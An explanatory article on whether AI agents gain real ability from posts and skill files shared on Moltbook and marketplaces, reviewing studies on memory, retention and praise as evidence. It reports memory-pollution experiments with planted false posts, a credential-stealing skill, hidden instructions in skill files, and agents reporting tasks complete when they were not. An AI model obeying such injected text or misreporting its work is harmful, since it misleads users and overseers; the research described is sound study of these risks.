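# Do AI agents gain real ability from what other agents post? How knowledge transfer between agents is tested

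## What agents pass to one another, and what counts as a gain in ability

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can search the web, edit files or send mail as well as write text. Since early 2026, large numbers of agents have also been writing for each other, posting tips, tutorials, measurements and code on forums, marketplaces and shared message boards. Other agents read these posts and often reply. Knowledge transfer occurs when an agent does better work because of what it read. Such improvement is much harder to observe than replies, which are easy to count.

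One of the busiest posts in the first weeks of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, was titled "Built an email-to-podcast skill today". The agent's user, a family physician, wanted to listen to a daily medical newsletter on the way to work, so the agent and the physician built a routine that turns the email into audio. In *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,413 upvotes and 76,384 comments on the post. For a companion paper, *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026), the same group classified a sample of comments from five Moltbook threads, two of them skill tutorials, and found that approval was the most common response. One agent replied, "Saving this to my local learnings".

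The thread would look the same if none of the agents that praised the podcast skill had installed it or used it to convert an email. The researchers had only the comments, so they could not tell whether thousands of agents now use the skill or none ever ran it.

### Agents, forums and marketplaces

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that the programmer Peter Steinberger created and that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw is a harness, meaning the software that gives a language model tools, manages its memory and loads files for it. The model is replaceable, and Chen and colleagues list Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and open-source models among those that Moltbook's agents use. Plain text files set an OpenClaw agent's "personality", its memory and its rules for dealing with its user and with other agents, according to *How do AI agents talk about science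 and research?* (2026). Two agents with the same model can therefore differ quite a lot in what they manage to do.

A model's context is the text in front of it at a given moment, including the user's request, the harness's instructions, and any file or web page the agent has opened. Reading a post does not change the model, so the post affects the agent only through the context. Once the post drops out of the context, it has no further effect unless the agent wrote something down. An agent's persistent memory consists of the files it keeps between sessions and can read again later. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that the model remembers what it saves to disk and that "there is no hidden state".

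A skill file is a written procedure, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a class of tasks. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the format used by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which a skill is a folder whose main file is a text file named SKILL.md. According to Agent Skills' *What are skills*, a guide to the open version of the format, an agent uses skills in three steps. At startup, it loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task seems to match a description, it reads the full instructions into its context. It then follows them, opening other files or running scripts as needed.

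Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with upvotes, comment threads and topic communities called submolts, but people are only supposed to watch. An agent joins by reading a skill file from the site. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, pointed out that this file also contains an instruction to return every four hours or more, fetch another page of instructions and follow them. So an agent often reads posts on a schedule and finds a use for them later, if at all, whereas a programmer usually goes to a help forum with a problem to solve.

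Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook (Associated Press, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, Fortune, 2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The site's own total, 2.85 million agents in early March, is a count of registrations. Chen and colleagues estimate that humans steered 15–20% of active posters to some degree, and the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* warns that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human. Human involvement matters a great deal for claims about machine culture but less here, because a good tip can help the agent that reads it whoever thought of it.

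Skill marketplaces are the other main channel. ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, is open to anyone whose account on the code-sharing site GitHub is old enough. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the registry tracks versions, downloads, stars and the results of security scans. None of these measures whether an agent does better with a skill than without it. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark for skill files, counts about 2,014,000 published skills across GitHub, marketplaces and partner collections, though a skill that appears in two of those places is counted twice. Nearly all of these skills are recent. Among those with usable dates, the first day with at least 100 new skills was 16 October 2025.

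People write many of these files, and agents write some. Anthropic recommends asking Claude, after a piece of work, to turn its successful approaches and common mistakes into a skill. Chen and colleagues treat Moltbook as one part of a larger cycle, in which agents learn methods while working on their users' tasks, exchange them through marketplaces and discuss them on forums.

### What a message can carry

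The physician's agent could share at least four things about its podcast, and another agent can do something different with each.

An agent could post an answer, meaning the result of one particular task, such as the finished audio of Tuesday's newsletter. Another agent whose user wants that audio has nothing left to do, but the file won't help it with Wednesday's newsletter. An answer gives the largest possible improvement on the task it solves, from failure to certain success. It helps with a later task only if that task includes the old one. An experimenter who tests the receiver on the same question the sender answered will therefore see a large effect but learn almost nothing about the receiver's ability.

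The agent could instead report a fact it came across, such as that a speech service cuts off any text above a certain length. This is an observation, or a measurement if it comes with numbers. A well-known Moltbook post reported that an agent had scanned all 286 skills then in the marketplace and found one that posed as a weather tool and stole passwords and keys. A reader couldn't work this out by reasoning and would have to repeat the scan, so the report can save it real work and steer it away from one bad download. But the reader still has to decide what to do with the report, which doesn't help it judge skills added after the scan. Observations also go out of date, and some never applied to the reader in the first place. Willison quotes an agent that found its output going wrong whenever it tried to explain the copy protection of an old games console. The agent added that the fault seemed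 to affect only its own model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which case the observation wouldn't apply to agents on other models.

Observations are also the best answer to a doubt Astral Codex Ten raised in Moltbook's first days about why one agent would know tricks that another doesn't, when most of them were copies of the same AI. The blogger guessed that agents discover things during their own projects. That is plausible for facts about the world outside the model, such as which service is down, which file is malicious, or which setting failed. It is much less obvious for general advice on how to write good code, which every copy could probably produce on request.

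An agent can run a finished artifact, such as the script that converts the email to audio, without understanding it or even reading it. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents that includes a program for extracting the fields of a form. Claude can run the program without loading either the code or the PDF into its context, and because the program is ordinary code, it does the same thing each time. The receiver gains the full benefit at once on any new form the program can handle, but it may gain nothing on other forms or on a computer that lacks a component the program needs. An artifact is also the easiest way to do harm, as the false weather tool shows, because its convenience comes from running code without reading it.

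Last, the agent could write out the steps: how to pull the text from the email, how to split it, and what to check before sending the audio. A procedure is the most general of the four, since a reader can adapt it to a legal newsletter or a school timetable. It is also the least certain to help, because the reader has to interpret the steps, needs the same tools and permissions, and spends context on reading them. In another post that Willison quotes, an agent explained how it controlled its user's Android phone over a private network, and linked to a setup guide. That guide is useless to an agent with no phone to control, and may not help one whose model can already use the phone tools well. Willison called the guide "really useful", but admitted in the same article that he had not been brave enough to install OpenClaw, so people as well as agents may approve of a procedure without testing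 it.

Real messages mix these. A typical skill folder holds a procedure, a script or two and some reference facts, so if an agent improves after loading one, we can't tell from that alone which part helped. If only the script helped, a better-written procedure would have added nothing, and an agent that cannot run scripts should not benefit.

### Talk, changed operation and skill

Chen and colleagues separate three things people may mean when they say that agents learn from each other. The first is talk that resembles learning, in which an agent confirms the worth of a post, extends it or asks about it. The second is what they call operational adaptation, in which an agent changes how it operates because of an exchange, for instance by saving a note to persistent memory. The third is cognitive learning, which is genuine understanding or the acquisition of a skill. They place their own findings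 at the level of talk. They also report some evidence of operational adaptation, because agents referred back to earlier posts, but they make no claim about cognitive learning.

These levels don't always build on one another. An agent can install a skill and use it well without ever posting a comment, which leaves no talk to study. It can also save a note that is false. Or it can make good use of a tip within a session but save nothing, so the benefit is real but doesn't last beyond that session.

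The cognitive level also joins two questions that are better apart. Whether a language model understands anything is an old dispute, and nobody is going to resolve it by looking at podcasts. Whether an agent now completes tasks that it used to fail is an ordinary empirical matter, and a verifier, a program or procedure that checks a result against the task's requirements, can settle it case by case. Did the audio file play? Did it contain the whole newsletter? The term capability gain covers only this second question. A capability gain is a rise in the receiver's checked success on tasks of a stated kind, at a stated cost, that the message caused. In symbols, for a receiver R, a class of tasks T, a cost limit c and a message m:

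gain = (success rate of R on T within c, with m) − (success rate of R on T within c, without m)

In an invented example, if an agent converts 34 of 100 newsletters correctly on its own and would convert 50 of the same 100 with the skill file, the gain is 16 percentage points. The gain can be negative when a message misleads the agent or displaces something more useful.

Leaving out any term in the definition changes the measured gain, usually making it look larger. If the receiver isn't stated, a benefit to a weak model can be mistaken for a benefit to all models, and if the class of tasks isn't stated, a copied answer can be mistaken for a skill. The limit on tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and time matters because reading and following a long file uses both, and an agent that used the same tokens on a second attempt might have done just as well. The word "caused" rules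 out a simple before-and-after comparison, since the agent may have received a better model or an easier batch of tasks in the meantime.

An agent is a model together with a harness and files, so it can gain an ability from a file even if it succeeds only while that file is in its folder. For the physician who wants a podcast, it makes no difference which part supplies the ability. One could object that such an agent has not gained an ability, just as a person with a calculator has not learned arithmetic. The objection does show that a gain depends on a particular combination of model, harness and files. If the file is deleted or the model is moved to another harness, the 16 points may vanish. The definition also leaves open whether the model could already have done the task with a better prompt or more attempts. Bringing out an ability that a model already has is known as elicitation, and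 closer testing may show that a gain in the sense above is only elicitation.

### The links between a post and a gain

An agent gains from another agent's post when the claim in the post is true and the agent reads it, keeps it, uses it, and does better work as a result. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Truth, unlike the others, is not strictly necessary, because a procedure can work even when the sender is wrong about why it works. Still, a false claim helps only by luck, and it is hard to tell from a forum thread which claims are false. When agents on Moltbook doubted another agent's story about its own past, the blogger at Astral Codex Ten found support for the story outside the thread, in a Reddit comment the agent's user had written eight months earlier.

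An agent may never read a skill it has downloaded, even though the download counts as an installation. The agent sees only each skill's name and description until a task seems to match, so the instructions of a vaguely described skill may stay out of its context for months.

Whether an agent keeps what it reads depends on the harness as much as on the agent. An agent that replies "Saving this to my local learnings" may not have written anything to a file. Even if it has, OpenClaw loads only a shortened copy of the long-term memory file once that file exceeds its size limit. OpenClaw also leaves out material from untrusted sources when it promotes daily notes to long-term memory, and a stranger's forum post would presumably count as untrusted.

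Then a suitable task has to come up, and the note has to be in the agent's context. When a user starts a fresh OpenClaw session, the notes from today and yesterday load automatically. Older daily notes stay on disk until the agent searches for them, which it may not do without some sign that they are relevant. Even if an agent finds the note and follows it exactly, it can do no better than it would have without it, because the advice was poor or because the agent could already do the task.

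These losses multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the agents on a forum read a certain post, half of those keep it, half of those use it when a suitable task arrives, and using it raises their success rate by 16 percentage points. Posting the advice then produces an average gain across the forum of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 16, or 2 points. A researcher who puts the same text straight into an agent's context and makes sure the agent follows it would instead measure the value of the advice when followed, which is the full 16 points.

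## How a post can change what another agent does later

On 29 January 2026, an agent on Moltbook published "The Nightly Build", a post urging other agents to do useful work while their users sleep. The agent said that at 3:00 each night it removed one small source of friction, for instance by writing a shortcut for a common log check. Another agent replied, "Setting this up tonight". *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments, reprints the exchange. If the second agent did set up a nightly routine, it did so on its own user's computer, where forum readers could not see it.

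### From the scheduled visit to the reply

An OpenClaw agent usually sees such a post during a scheduled visit to Moltbook. In early 2026, these visits happened during a "heartbeat", a run in which the agent checks whether anything needs attention. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic accounts, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. Dube and colleagues found that the checklist agents fetched from Moltbook on each visit included instructions to "upvote generously" and "leave thoughtful comments", so an agent may reply approvingly only because it is following the checklist.

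*Form Without Function* (2026) compares activity on Moltbook before and after six changes to the site's instruction files. The number of posts fell by 48% when Moltbook redesigned the checklist around 1 March. The comparison has only four days of data after the redesign, and other events that week could have contributed, but a drop that large suggests that the instructions drive much of what agents do there. OpenClaw's current default heartbeat doesn't include such recurring checks, so a user who wants regular forum visits has to schedule them.

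Moltbook's servers could record which agents opened "The Nightly Build". An outside researcher learns of a visit only if the agent votes or comments.

Once the agent opens the post, the text enters its context along with much other material. Dube and colleagues inspected the set-up of one agent, Corvus, and counted about 25,300 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions, personality and memory files, and Moltbook data before any post was added. A typical post of 200 tokens makes up less than 0.8% of the total. They take this as a reason to think that an agent's own files mostly determine what it writes. But a text's share of the context is a weak guide to its influence, since a user's request is often even shorter and still determines what the agent does next. Length matters more because the harness cuts long tool results at 4,000 characters, so the end of a long tutorial may never reach the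 model.

Everyone can see the agent's reply, which Moltbook stores permanently, but the reply doesn't show whether the agent set up the nightly routine. That takes a separate tool call to schedule a job or edit a file, which the agent may make in the same run, later, or never. Of the comments Dube and colleagues collected, 94.7% replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, so agents rarely came back to report how things went. Someone with access to the agent's computer could quickly check by looking for the scheduled job.

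### The goldfish horizon

After the visit, the post lasts only if it is copied from the context into the agent's daily notes or long-term memory file. Dube and colleagues argue that OpenClaw never copies forum posts there automatically. They call this the "goldfish horizon", because the agent has access to social content only while producing its current text. By their definition, learning requires a lasting change in an agent's behaviour attributable to information from another agent, and they conclude that the architecture doesn't support this for forum posts.

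Moltbook as a whole can still change even if every agent forgets the posts it reads right after using them. An agent reads several posts and writes a new one that combines them, other agents read that one, and ideas build up in the shared stream. An observer who finds that February's posts refer to January's could easily mistake this for learning by the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tested whether an agent's next posts moved closer to its earlier popular posts than to its unpopular ones, and found no more movement than in shuffled data. This is consistent with agents forgetting, and so gives some support for distinguishing change in the platform from learning by its agents, although an agent could also ignore votes and still use a good tip in its user's work.

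The goldfish comparison overstates how much agents forget. Unless the user turns on isolation, OpenClaw runs heartbeats in the same session as the user's own conversation, so a post can remain in the context until the session resets or the harness condenses older messages. The agent can also write to its memory files at any time. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often posts read during heartbeats affect an agent's later work. The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook and had OpenClaw agents read posts with false claims during heartbeats, such as a recommendation of a software version with a known security flaw. The agents then did some ordinary work, and in most conditions the researchers asked them to save what they had learned. The researchers then opened a fresh session and set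 a task to which the false claim was relevant. Five agents each faced nine cases, so each rate below is based on 45 runs.

| Request to save | Agent saved the claim | Claim swayed the later answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% |
| Explicit instruction to update long-term memory | 91% | 76% |

When users didn't ask them to save anything, the agents behaved as Dube and colleagues would predict. But users do ask their agents to save things, and an ordinary request often carried a stranger's claim into a new session. When the false post was one of 20 in the feed, the strongest request still led agents to save it in 29% of runs, and the post swayed 18% of later answers. By Dube and colleagues' definition of learning, these agents learned from another account, and their work got worse as a result. Zhang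 and colleagues used a single small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a version of OpenClaw from January 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for other agents. Their method is a more lasting contribution than the rates because it lets an experimenter who owns the agents observe the exposure, the saved file and the later answer separately.

Dube and colleagues acknowledge that they inspected only one agent and that others may be set up differently. They propose testing their explanation with an experiment in which agents store what they read in the feed and researchers look for lasting changes they can trace to particular peers.

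OpenClaw has changed its memory system since then. OpenClaw's *Dreaming (experimental)* describes a process, off by default, that moves notes into long-term memory. OpenClaw's newer *Dreaming* says the process runs every night by default but doesn't take in heartbeat sessions. OpenClaw agents now remember more automatically, but a forum post still gets into long-term memory mainly when the agent writes it there.

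To affect a later answer, a saved note also has to be retrieved when it is relevant. In the financial cases with a feed of 20 posts, agents saved the false claim in 60% of runs after the strongest request, but it swayed only 33% of later answers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of OpenClaw agents, found memory across sessions "fairly unreliable". It also points out that OpenClaw loads the long-term memory file only in private sessions, so an agent might know a trick in a private chat with its user but not in a group chat. The forum has no record of this step, but a researcher can trace it in the agent's logs, which record the files it opened and the commands it ran.

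### What a trace between posts establishes

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), who studied the podcast thread, are more optimistic. In *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, they write that agents teach each other "in concrete and traceable ways". They base this on a month of daily observation across Moltbook and several other platforms.

In Chen and colleagues' best example, an agent found a weakness in a shared skill file that could let hidden instructions take over an agent that loaded the file, and it published a warning. Within 24 hours, another agent had built and shared a tool for checking skills, and others had criticised and improved it. The warning very plausibly led to the tool, which anyone could test on good and bad skill files, although they report no such test. But the second agent received only an observation about a danger. An agent that can write a checking program within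 a day could probably have written it the day before, if anyone had pointed out the need. The warning changed what the agent did, but there is little reason to think it gave the agent a new ability.

Another example from Chen and colleagues is the podcast skill. Commenters gave the agent that posted it better ways to split the text and personalise the audio. To show that the advice helped, someone would have to compare the audio before and after the changes. Chen and colleagues also describe a day on which three of the five top posts formed a chain of ideas about memory, ending with the claim that forgetting improves retrieval. Agents reading a shared stream of posts would produce such a chain even if none of them remembered anything.

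Chen and colleagues present their observations as a source of research questions, not as empirical findings, and one person coded the material. They concede that agents may reproduce habits of human forums from their training data, and that the agents' similar memory systems probably reflect OpenClaw's defaults. They can trace a path from one public post to the next, but they have no data on whether a post affects the work an agent does for its user.

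### How mentions of capabilities spread

A larger dataset doesn't remove this difficulty. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, searched 370,737 Moltbook posts for keywords that stand for 47 capabilities. They classed 29 as benign (such as GitHub and Python), 11 as dual-use (such as trading and automation) and 7 as risky (such as software exploits). They then modeled the spread of mentions like an infection, where a community becomes active when one of its agents mentions a capability and susceptible again when the discussion stops.

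In epidemiology, the basic reproduction number R₀ is the average number of new cases that one case produces in a population without immunity. Here it is supposed to give the number of communities that one active community activates. Zerhoudi and colleagues estimate it with the formula

R₀ = 1 / (1 − f)

where f is the share of agents that mentioned a capability of the given sort, out of the 18,350 agents that mentioned any of the 47. For dual-use capabilities f is 71.7%, so R₀ is 1 / 0.283, or 3.53. The results for benign and risky capabilities are 2.33 and 1.26.

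An R₀ above 1 normally means that an infection keeps spreading, but this formula gives a value above 1 for any f above zero, as Zerhoudi and colleagues themselves note. The formula also doesn't include which agents read whose posts, so it would still give 3.53 if 71.7% of the agents had already been talking about trading and automation when they arrived on Moltbook. The result depends on which agents are counted, and dividing by all 46,872 lowers the range to 1.09–1.39.

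A separate test of timing is more informative. The researchers shuffled the dates of the mentions 1,000 times while keeping each agent in its own communities. Benign and dual-use mentions clustered in time more than the shuffled ones did, as one would expect if agents picked up topics from each other, but risky mentions did not. A shared cause, such as a news story or a popular new tool that many users tried in the same week, could also produce clustering, and Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the two explanations.

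They call their subject "capability awareness", and they say post data cannot show whether an agent that mentions a capability can use it. An agent running on Claude could already write Python before it joined Moltbook. They argue that agents must be exposed to a capability before they can adopt it, so the speed of exposure limits how fast capabilities can spread. That holds for exposure in general, but mentions are a poor measure of it, because some agents read a post and never mention it, and others get the same skill from a marketplace or from their users.

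### One agent teaches another to download papers

The case that comes closest to showing a transfer of ability involved just two agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues describe how twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with OpenClaw agents, mostly trying to make them fail. Their ninth case study looked at cooperation. An agent named Doug had worked out, with human help, how to download research papers. The researchers prompted Doug to teach this to Mira, an agent that ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, but had a different set-up on its own virtual machine.

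Doug began with a command for fetching a PDF from a large online archive of papers. Mira checked its machine for a web browser and found none. It then ran Doug's command and got a file of only 1.9 kilobytes, far too small for a paper. The file contained a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Mira tried the paper's summary page with another tool and got a CAPTCHA there too. It concluded that the archive was blocking requests from data centres, and asked Doug how it dealt with this.

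Doug replied that it had downloaded the same paper without trouble earlier that day, but that this might have been luck. It suggested asking a human to send the file, trying the archive's separate export address, or solving the CAPTCHA in a browser. It also explained how its own browser worked and posted the configuration script. Mira tried the export address and reported that it worked.

This is much better evidence than a promising reply on a forum, because Mira failed the task twice, received specific information, and then succeeded on the same machine. The exchange also shows that the useful part of the advice was a single fact about the archive, since Doug's original procedure had failed in Mira's environment.

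Shapira and colleagues go further and argue that the exchange raised Mira's general capacity by giving Mira a browser for future tasks. The dialogue they print doesn't show this, because it ends when the export address works, before Mira has installed a browser, downloaded a second paper or started a new session. The evidence that the address worked is Mira's own report, and elsewhere in the study agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system contradicted them.

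Even if the download did succeed, it's unclear from this one case whether Doug's advice was the reason, because nobody ran a copy of Mira without it. Mira might have thought of the export address on its own at the next attempt. The archive's blocking may also have been intermittent, since Doug had got through earlier with no special measures, in which case retrying the first link could have worked. Shapira and colleagues set out only to document an instance of apparent cooperation, and the case does that.

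### A test of retention

To find out whether Mira kept anything from the lesson, an experimenter would end the session, start a new one and ask Mira for a different paper. Mira must not have access to the conversation with Doug or to any forum thread that repeats the advice, because it could read the advice again. Mira may use any notes it made, since those files are part of the agent. A verifier would check that each download is a complete PDF of the right paper. A copy of Mira from just before the lesson would attempt the same downloads at the same time, so that any change in the archive's blocking affects both.

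Researchers already use this design for memories from earlier task attempts. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents wrote to memory during 100 tasks. The experimenters then froze the memory and set 50 new tasks of the same kind. Agents with memory solved 47 to 49 of them, depending on how they chose which memories to keep, while agents without memory solved 39.

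A good retention test also records whether the agent used what it had stored. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests several versions of a memory built from failures on 16 tasks. On 86 new tasks, the memory raised the success rate by 9 to 17 percentage points. The only version that failed to beat the starting point was the one that agents never used. The benefit also disappeared when the new tasks contained few failures of the kind the memory could repair, so Mira's test should include papers that it can't already download.

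Better results in a new session still don't prove that the content of the notes caused them. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested agents on a series of research tasks on energy systems, with a fresh session for each task. Some agents received summary cards from earlier tasks in the series, some received cards from an unrelated series, and some received none. For two models, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards raised final performance about as much as the relevant ones. It would therefore be useful to also test a copy of Mira with equally long notes on another subject.

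If Mira fails the test, the experimenter can put Doug's advice back into its context and repeat the task. Success would then mean that the advice was good but Mira had failed to save it or find it again. Another failure would suggest that the advice helped with one paper and doesn't extend to others.

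## Praise, upvotes and downloads as evidence that a claim is correct

Testing whether Mira kept its lesson takes a verifier, a second copy of the agent and a supply of fresh papers. Hardly any forum posts or skill files get such a test. Most get only endorsement, such as praise in replies, upvotes, stars and downloads, which shows approval but doesn't test the claim. These signs of approval are very easy to look up, and a popular post has thousands of them. If they were even a moderately good guide to whether a claim is correct, they could save a lot of testing.

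### What agents write in reply

Chen and colleagues, who studied the podcast thread, also counted the kinds of reply agents give each other. They collected 68,228 Moltbook posts over 12 days and kept 28,683 after removing automated spam. Two raters then sorted 138 comments from five threads into categories.

| Kind of reply | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Validation (affirms the post's worth) | 22% |
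| Spam | 19% |
| Extension (adds knowledge) | 18% |
| Application | 12% |
| Question | 8% |
| Reflection on the agent's own thinking | 7% |

The raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), so the categories are probably sound as descriptions of comments. But the raters judged only what kind of reply each comment was, and nobody checked any claims in the five threads, so we can't use the 22% to estimate how often praise goes to a correct post.

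The comments classed as application (12%, or about 17) may all come from agents that hadn't tried the tip and so didn't know whether it worked. The example Chen and colleagues give is an agent's promise to save the post, and the heartbeat experiments showed that agents often don't use what they save.

All these percentages rest on few comments. Even if the 138 were a random sample, the true share of validation could lie anywhere from 15% to 29%, and they came from five hand-picked threads. Chen and colleagues report that the rate of validation falls within the range found in human learning communities, but they took the human figures from earlier publications and ran no matched comparison. Even if the rates are similar, human praise may be more informative, because a student who writes "great explanation" under a solution has often just tried to solve the problem.

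Chen and colleagues write only that the discourse "structurally resembles peer learning". Two of their other results bear on how much checking goes on. Statements outnumber questions by 11.4 to 1, although questions attract more upvotes. An agent that asks which version of a program a script needs is closer to testing the script than one that praises it. Posts about procedures also draw significantly more engagement than other posts, although procedures are the kind of message least certain to help a reader.

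### When praise is evidence

Praise is evidence for a claim only if true claims attract more of it than false ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

P(true | praise) = P(praise | true) × P(true) / [P(praise | true) × P(true) + P(praise | false) × P(false)]

In a hypothetical forum, half of the tips are correct, and an agent praises 30% of the correct tips it reads and 20% of the false ones. If it reads 100 tips, it praises 15 correct ones and 10 false ones, so a tip it praises has a 60% chance of being correct, up from 50%. A reader who relied on the praise would still be wrong 40% of the time. If the agent also praised 30% of the false tips, its praise would leave the chance at 50%.

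The ratio between the two rates, here 1.5, determines how much praise raises the probability that a tip is correct. An agent that praises nearly everything has a ratio close to 1. If it praises 90% of correct tips and 80% of false ones, its praise raises the probability only to 53%. A lack of praise from this agent is more informative. It withholds praise from 5 correct tips and 10 false ones, so the probability for those tips falls to 33%.

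An agent can do better than a ratio of 1 without running anything, because it may already know that a command doesn't exist or notice that the steps contradict each other. But this only works for claims the model could have judged from its training. A new observation, such as that a speech service cuts off long texts, looks equally plausible whether or not it is true. Since new observations are what a reader most needs from other agents, praise is likely to be least reliable for the posts that could help the most.

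Replies that report a specific result deserve more weight than general praise. When Mira told Doug that the download had produced a file of 1.9 kilobytes, it gave a detail that an agent would normally get only by running the command. Models can invent such details, but specific claims can be checked more easily than a comment like "great tip".

### Ten replies from one model

If ten agents like those in the first example judged the same tip independently and all praised it, each reply would multiply the odds that it is correct by 1.5. Together, the ten replies would raise the odds from even to about 58 to 1 (1.5 to the tenth power), a probability of 98%.

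If the ten agents are instead copies of one model with similar instructions, and always react to a tip in the same way, then once one of them has praised the tip, the other nine will too, whether it is right or wrong. Their replies add no evidence, so the probability that the tip is right stays at 60%.

Real copies won't always react alike, because they have different memories and instructions and a model's output is partly random. But even a little shared behavior makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose ten agents all share the same reaction to 1% of tips and react independently to the rest. Ten independent agents would unanimously praise a correct tip about six times in a million. Shared reactions would produce unanimous praise for 0.3% of correct tips and 0.2% of false ones. So when all ten praise a tip, a shared reaction is almost certainly the reason, and the probability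 that the tip is correct is still about 60%.

Using different models is only a partial safeguard, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions. It measured each option's popularity from Wikipedia data, which had an average correlation of 0.70 with the models' own familiarity with the options. The models favored popular options most on questions designed as traps, where a popular answer competes with a correct but less popular one. On those questions, the correlation between being right and choosing a popular option was −0.89, compared with +0.19 in a reversed control. The design of the trap questions probably produces part of that negative correlation, since a wrong choice there tends to be a popular one. Still, if a false tip resembles something common in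 the training text, agents on several different models may all approve of it.

A forum also doesn't show how many agents read a tip and didn't reply. In the invented example, 40 independent readers would on average give a correct tip 12 praising replies and a false one 8. Ten praising replies are nearly as likely for a false tip as for a correct one, so they raise the probability that the tip is correct only from 50% to 51%. If there had been only ten independent readers and all of them had praised the tip, the probability would have risen to 98%, but the two threads would look the same.

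### What else makes a model approve

Language models tend to agree with whoever is writing to them, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training on human ratings, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Moltbook's checklist also advised agents to upvote generously. *Form Without Function* points out that Moltbook offers no reward or functional motive for taking part, so an agent loses nothing by praising a bad tip. These factors raise the rate of praise for both true and false claims, which brings the ratio of the two rates closer to 1.

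*Advertising to Agents* (2026) examined how agents choose between tools in a registry where each provider writes its own listing. It compared pairs of listings that differed in one respect, such as an added phrase of praise ("A world-class weather forecast tool") or an added checkable specification. The study fixed its hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, gave the checkable claims no more weight than the praise. When a listing gave a numeric limit in prose, praise beside it drew the models toward tools that couldn't do the job. Larger models may read more carefully, but many people run agents on small models because they are cheap.

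A false report of popularity can also change a model's judgment. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had models pick the better of two answers after inserting statements that most people favored the wrong one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points on all four sets of human preference data, with the largest drop from 76% to 65%. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, were less affected on factual questions but not on the preference data. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 typically began with its own assessment, then considered the supposed consensus and gradually revised its reasons to fit.

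*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes a similar case in shopping. DeepSeek-R1 first chose the best product and gave sensible technical reasons. After the experimenters added "Amazon's Choice" and similar phrases to a worse product, it recommended that product instead. In a task about reviewing academic papers, the false cues included a claim that a project had over 12,000 stars on GitHub. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are now old models, so these effects may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

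If models respond to popularity, early votes can produce later ones, and a post may become popular largely by accident. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tested this by having agents and people choose songs. One group chose independently from a randomly ordered list. Another saw how many recommendations each song had, in an order unrelated to popularity. A third saw the counts with the most popular songs listed first. As the title indicates, the agents were prone to herding.

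The comparison between conditions matters because people and agents might pick the top song simply because it is on top. When they chose independently, most of the models showed little preference for early positions, while people showed more. List order therefore probably explains less of the herding among agents than among people, unless visible counts make agents favor the top of the list. The experiment shows that vote counts depend partly on earlier vote counts, but it can't show whether herding leads agents to believe false claims, because there is no correct song to choose.

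This effect may have fewer chances to occur on Moltbook than on a music chart, at least for comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a network analysis of the site, found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents occurred when one commented on a new post with fewer than 10 upvotes. Posts with 100 to 999 upvotes accounted for only 0.5%. Agents therefore usually first encountered each other through a post that had few upvotes to influence the commenter.

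### Who is behind the comments and votes

So far the praise has come from agents, even if easily swayed ones. Li's main subject is how much of Moltbook's activity came from people. OpenClaw agents visit the site on a schedule, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

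CoV = standard deviation of the time between posts / average time between posts

Li counted an agent as autonomous if its CoV was below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it was above 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.

There are good reasons to doubt these shares. An agent doesn't post on every visit. If it visits at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on a tenth of its visits has a CoV of 0.95, even with no human involved. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits. A few long gaps, such as when the user's laptop is off, can then push its CoV above 1. Li acknowledges that hosting problems or an agent's configured personality could also make posting irregular, and looks for other evidence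 to support the classification.

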